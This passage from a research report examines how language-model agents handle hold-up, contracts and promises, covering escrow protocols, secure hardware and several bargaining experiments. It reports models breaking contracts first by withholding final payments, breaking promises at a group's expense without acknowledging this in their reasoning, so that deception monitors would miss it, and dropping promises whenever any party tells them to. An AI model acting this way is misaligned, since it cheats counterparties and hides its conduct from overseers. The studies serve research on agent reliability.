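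Alice and Bob have to trust the chip and the manufacturer's system for certifying it, instead of each other. The design also does not cover *side-channel attacks*, which infer secrets from things like the time a calculation takes. The hardware can prove that a program ran, but not that its result is any good, so a buyer would still pay for a forecast that the program computed correctly from outdated data.

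The table compares one purchase under each system.

| System | Who commits first | What stays locked, and for how long | Who can stop or complete the deal alone | Who decides whether the work is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | The buyer signs first, but the seller is the first to spend anything | Nothing | A seller can take the payment and not deliver, and a facilitator can refuse to settle | Nobody |
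| AP2 | The user, by signing a mandate | Nothing under AP2 itself | Depends on the payment method | Nobody |
| Virtuals' ACP | Both sign an agreement | Payment and finished work, until the evaluation | The evaluator | The evaluator |
| ERC-8183 | The buyer, by depositing the price | The price, until a verdict or the expiry date | The buyer before the deposit, the evaluator afterwards | The evaluator, who may be the buyer |
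| PACT | The buyer, then the seller with a bond | The bond, and possibly the price, until the challenge window or any dispute ends | After signing, either can default, at a cost | A repeat run, a hardware or mathematical proof, or a jury |
| A402 | The buyer, by funding a channel | The channel's balance, until one side closes it and the time for objections passes | Either can close the channel, but neither can take an unearned payment | A program in secure hardware |

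### Proving that an agent has forgotten

Secure hardware could also help when someone is selling information. Suppose Bob knows a cheaper way to run Alice's factory, which would save her 100. She won't pay until she has seen the idea, but once she has seen it, she doesn't need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox decades ago. Showing the idea is like a sunk investment, because Bob can't take it back if the talks fail.

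A program might be able to commit to forgetting what it has seen, which a person can't do. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) suggests that a buyer, Alice, send an agent to inspect Bob's idea inside secure hardware, which deletes what the agent learned unless the two sides make a deal. Suppose the idea is worth 100 to Alice, and one of her competitors would pay Bob 60 for it. If the talks fail, Alice gets nothing and Bob can still earn 60. A deal therefore leaves them 40 to divide, and an equal split sets the price at 80. Without the deletion, Alice could take the idea and pay nothing.

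Forgetting can also make an agent less stubborn. In some bargaining models, parties delay agreement to build a reputation for never giving in. An agent that provably forgets earlier offers can't maintain that reputation. Schlegel and Sun also let an agent commit to forgetting things it has yet to observe. This could help in a commitment race, where an agent may want to prove that it made its demand without knowing the other side's.

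The scheme works only if nobody keeps a hidden copy, but researchers have already used side-channel attacks to extract secrets from this kind of hardware. Even if every copy is deleted, Alice learns whether her agent made a deal. If she told it to buy at any price up to the idea's value and it refused to pay 80, she knows that the idea is worth less than 80 to her. Schlegel and Sun assume that an agent can use the technology only once. If Alice could send a new agent with different instructions each time, she might work out much of the idea from a series of refusals.

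## How language-model agents behave in hold-up experiments

People often don't use backward induction, which most predictions about hold-up assume. In the land-assembly experiments, for example, the last seller did not come out ahead, contrary to theory. Language models learn from human writing, so they might not use backward induction either. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues tested this with a game that economists had already run with people.

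### One investment under five arrangements

A seller can spend 8 (in thousands of dollars) to adapt a unit to one buyer's needs. This raises the unit's value to the buyer from 10 to 22, so adapting creates a net gain of 4. Nobody else wants the unit. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted it, but no court can verify this, so a contract can't make the price depend on it. Both parties first decide whether to take part, and the seller then decides whether to adapt. The rest depends on the arrangement:

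- *No contract.* The buyer names a price, which the seller accepts or rejects. A seller who has already spent the 8 will take almost anything, so the buyer offers 0 or 1. A seller who foresees this doesn't adapt.
- *Reference price.* The rules are the same but mention 15 as a commonly quoted price that binds nobody. This changes no payoff, so the seller still shouldn't adapt.
- *Fixed price.* The sale takes place at 15 whatever the seller has done. The seller would save the 8, and the buyer would pay 15 for a unit worth 10, so the buyer refuses to sign.
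- *Binding option.* The buyer can buy at 15 or not at all. It will buy only an adapted unit, so the seller adapts and earns 15 − 8 = 7.
- *Renegotiable option.* The buyer can buy at 15 or let the option lapse and offer its own price. It lets the option lapse and offers almost nothing, so the seller doesn't adapt.

*Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reported an experiment with 960 participants that included four of these arrangements. Yao and colleagues tested all five with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and told each agent to maximise its principal's profit. The table shows how often both parties took part and the seller adapted.

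| Arrangement | Prediction | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | No investment | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | No investment | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | No investment | 23.4% | 0% (no buyer signed) |
| Binding option | Investment | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | No investment | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents played 96 business scenarios, such as fitting a seawater treatment unit to an aquarium's tanks, in three pairings of the two models. Sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with a binding option and in none of the 864 games with either no contract, a reference price or a renegotiable option. In those 864 games the agents still traded the unadapted unit, so their combined gain was 10 instead of 14, and the buyer took nearly all of it.

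People were much less predictable. Of 64 human pairs offered the fixed price, 46 signed, even though the seller then had no financial reason to adapt. Fifteen of the sellers adapted anyway.

### What the agents were responding to

No seller adapted without a binding option, so those games gave no evidence of what a buyer would have paid for an adapted unit. Yao and colleagues put new buyer agents in that position, and every one offered at most 1 for a unit worth 22. Opus buyers that had already played the opening of the game made offers of at least 8 in 11 of 64 cases without a contract and in 3 of 64 with a renegotiable option. But on average, adapting raised a buyer's offer by no more than 1.43, so a seller who spent 8 on it would have lost money.

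The instruction to maximise profit doesn't explain the result either. Yao and colleagues removed it, and in other versions they also removed the payoff formulas, the statement that the deal was a one-off, or the request for a written reason. The pattern stayed the same. Across all versions, 5,194 sellers had to decide whether to adapt without a binding option, and two did so. One of them, a DeepSeek model, expected the buyer to pay the full 22. It received an offer of 1, accepted it and lost 7. (Even without the instruction, each agent was still acting as a firm's sales or purchasing agent, which may be enough to suggest profit as the aim.)

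An agent might also have adapted because it had learned from economics texts that binding options protect investment, without working out the payoffs. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that adapting would lose money even with a binding option. For example, if the option price were 9 in the original game, the buyer would buy even an unadapted unit, worth 10, so the seller would spend 8 on adapting and gain nothing. In one of the new games, the unadapted unit was worth 17, the option price was 21 and adapting cost 30, so a seller who adapted would make the sale but lose 9. In others, the option price was higher than the value of the adapted unit, so the buyer would never buy.

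Of the 185 sellers that faced such a decision, 184 declined to adapt. The one that adapted expected to renegotiate the price, although the contract ruled that out.

In the last check, the seller could name the price. Without a contract, every seller adapted, charged 21 or 22 and kept at least 13 after costs. With a renegotiable option, none adapted. The buyer could insist on paying 15 for an adapted unit, which would leave the seller with 7, while an unadapted unit sold for 9 or 10 and cost nothing to prepare. The option had encouraged people to invest, but here it discouraged the agents. A firm that gives its agents a standard contract should therefore check which party will have the stronger position when they renegotiate.

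### Why a contract that people can ignore still helps them

Fairness can explain why some people invest without a contract. If the buyer pays 15 for an adapted unit, each side gains 7, whereas an equal split on an unadapted unit gives them 5 each. A seller who trusts the buyer to share the net gain should therefore adapt the unit. But fairness doesn't explain why the renegotiable option raised investment from 41.5 to 67.2 per cent, because the buyer is free to set the price in both cases.

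Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract served as a reference point, an idea Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed in 2008. In their theory, a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to, and a party who gets less may retaliate by doing the job badly. A seller who has signed a contract that mentions 15 may be offended by an offer of 4 and reject it, although rejecting it costs the seller 4. A buyer who expects this reaction will offer more, which makes it safer for the seller to adapt.

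Other experiments with people support the idea. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) compared contracts that fixed the price with contracts that let one side choose it later, and the flexible ones led to more retaliation. In *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012), a seller agreed to deliver a good on Wednesday, and both sides then learned which day the buyer needed it. The good was worth 100 on the right day and 50 on any other, and the seller could ask for more money to change the date.

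A comparison group bargained over the same change, with the same payoffs if the talks failed, but had not signed a contract. Sellers with a contract asked for 45 per cent less extra money than sellers without one, and buyers with a contract were more likely to reject any given increase. The parties' outside options can't explain these differences, since they were identical in both groups.

The agents showed almost no sign of this. Yao and colleagues told 768 seller agents that they had already spent the 8 and offered them either 1 or 4. All accepted, whether or not they had a contract that mentioned 15. One explained that in a one-time deal, "rejecting buys no future leverage".

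In one small exception, Opus sellers who weren't asked for a written reason rejected offers of 0 in 21 of 65 cases with a renegotiable option, compared with 2 of 96 without a contract. This might be a trace of the human reaction. But a seller loses nothing by rejecting 0, and a buyer can avoid rejection by offering 1, so these rejections wouldn't protect an investment.

### How other conditions might change the result

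The human and agent figures come from separate studies with different rewards and interfaces, so the exact gap between them means little. The agents' result applies most directly to strangers who trade once, exchange no free-form messages and settle the price with a single offer. Deployed agents may be able to haggle, meet again or learn how others have behaved.

Haggling alone might not make it worthwhile for the seller to adapt the unit. If the agents split the unit's value equally, the seller would get 11 for an adapted unit and 5 for an unadapted one. The extra 6 doesn't cover the 8 it costs to adapt the unit.

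Reputation could do more to prevent hold-up. A buyer known for paying 9 for adapted units would gain 13 from each deal, instead of the 10 it gets by paying nothing for an unadapted unit. Paying nothing for one adapted unit would save it 9, but if later sellers heard of this and stopped adapting, it would gain 3 less on every later deal. It would therefore do better to keep paying 9 if it expected more than three further deals. This works only if sellers can recognise the buyer, and a firm that can start a new agent under a new name could escape its record.

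### Agents that write their own contracts

*CT-Bench*, the test in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, lets agents talk before they commit. Two players cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the other. They must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a red or blue square. One player starts with the red chips and the other with the blue ones. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing.

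On some boards both players can finish alone, and on others neither can. On *asymmetric* boards only Red can finish alone, so Blue needs Red's help and has the weaker bargaining position.

In the main version, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforces these promises. On average, players failed to keep them 32 per cent of the time, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen model. The players could also negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game began:

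- A *code-enforced trading contract* lists the squares each player will pay for. A program transfers the chip when the partner moves there, and a player who can't pay scores zero.
- A *natural-language trading contract* covers the same kind of promise, but the agreement stays in the form of the players' conversation. Another model reads it at every turn and decides whether it covers the move.
- A *points contract* makes a player who reaches the goal give the other up to 20 points.

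With code-enforced trading contracts, the players' joint reward rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum, or from about 108 points to 125. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with a contract and 61 per cent without one.

The natural-language version reduced this figure to 46 per cent, although its contracts covered about as many squares as the code-enforced ones. Both kinds usually covered slightly too few squares, so the players still had to trade. Players with natural-language contracts proposed half as many trades as those with code-enforced contracts, and when they refused a trade, they usually said that the contract already gave them what they needed. The problem seems to have been that they were overconfident in an incomplete contract.

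On asymmetric boards, the code-enforced trading contracts raised Blue's reward by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to Red's. Red could have demanded something in return for helping Blue but seldom managed to, perhaps because it had to work out the value of each square and plan a new route at the same time. Points are easier to bargain over, and on 39 per cent of asymmetric boards the points contracts entitled only one player to receive anything from the other. When Red made take-it-or-leave-it demands, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

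The six models in this test, which included GPT-4.1 and two Llama 4 models, were already dated when the results appeared in July 2026. Each played only against a copy of itself, and all but GPT-4.1 played each board once with each kind of contract. Blue's gain may not last with stronger models. The buyers in the hold-up game easily found the lowest price a seller would accept, and a Red player with the same skill might take most of the value the contract creates.

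### Keeping a contract once the other side has performed

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep contracts that nothing enforces. A customer and a caterer agree on prices, deliveries and payments, then carry out the contract over 11 weeks, during which ingredients may spoil, get lost or change in price.

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 per cent of the contracts weren't good for both sides. None of the contracts included terms for handling problems such as late delivery unless the prompt suggested them.

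Sajja and colleagues separately tested whether models fulfil their contracts by pairing each model with a program that kept to the contract until the other side broke it. The models broke it first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, when it played the customer. It typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the food. As suppliers, the models broke the contract first in 16 to 42 per cent of games, compared with about 3 per cent for the rule-following program. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't reduce the rate.

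The parties couldn't renegotiate after signing, so a customer that withheld the last payment was defaulting rather than engaging in hold-up. But the caterer was exposed for the same reason as in hold-up, because it had already sunk its costs. Holding the final payment in escrow from the start would have prevented this.

The prompts told the agents to maximise their own payoff. When Sajja and colleagues also told them not to break the contract first, or said that the parties would deal with each other repeatedly, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. This suggests that reputation can influence agents, at least when somebody points it out. The added instructions also reduced the agents' earnings, and suppliers that received both earned much less than the rule-following program. A principal who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave them out.

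Models may also rely less on trust than people do when choosing a contract. Yao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Samuel Kirshner and colleagues in which models acting as employers mostly chose enforceable incentive contracts, while human employers often promised unenforceable bonuses.

### Promises and threats in larger groups

Agents that depend on one another may have to rely on each other's promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games with three to five players. Each model saw every player's public promise, including its own, then chose its action in private. The models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of cases, and the rate barely changed with group size.

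The rate of broken promises makes the models look less trustworthy than they were, because the experimenters chose the promises and some were foolish to keep. In one game, players choose an effort from 0 to 5. Each receives three times the lowest effort in the group and pays twice their own. If one player has promised 0, a player who keeps a promise of 5 loses 10 and helps nobody. Models broke 72.9 per cent of promises when they could gain by doing so without harming the group. More worryingly, they broke promises in 38.4 per cent of cases where they could gain only at the group's expense. In most cases of promise-breaking, the model's written reasoning didn't acknowledge that it was breaking a promise, so a monitor that searches for talk of deception would miss many of them.

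An agent may also drop a promise because the wrong person tells it to. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that in group chats, larger models and models that reason before answering abandoned promises when anyone directly told them to. Smaller models kept their promises even after being released by the person they had promised. In the example of the buyer and two suppliers, C might be able to get B to drop its promise to A just by telling B to forget it, which would not work if the promise were a signed contract in code.

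Research on holdout among language-model agents is at an early stage. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) compares bargaining rules using only 18 games. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) has the same group negotiate several times and vote on every proposal, so trust from one game can affect the next. This setup resembles a group of regular trading partners more than a developer buying plots from strangers.

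Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 threat scenarios for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In early trials, some models never gave in, while others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to harmful ones. Oesterheld and colleagues then rewrote the prompts to get more varied and sensible responses, so their results don't show how often agents would normally give in to extortion.

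Their aim was to give a model a surrogate goal, so that it would respond to a threatener burning $100 of its own money just as it would to one spending $100 on harming its principal. Simply explaining this in the prompt worked poorly. Two other methods did much better. One trained the model on examples, and the other divided the task into three steps:

1. The model decides whether the message contains a threat to burn money.
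2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the equivalent harmful threat.
3. The model responds to the rewritten threat in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

The fresh conversation matters because a model that knew the original threat was harmless might refuse more often. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, and in their scenarios the model could only give in or refuse.
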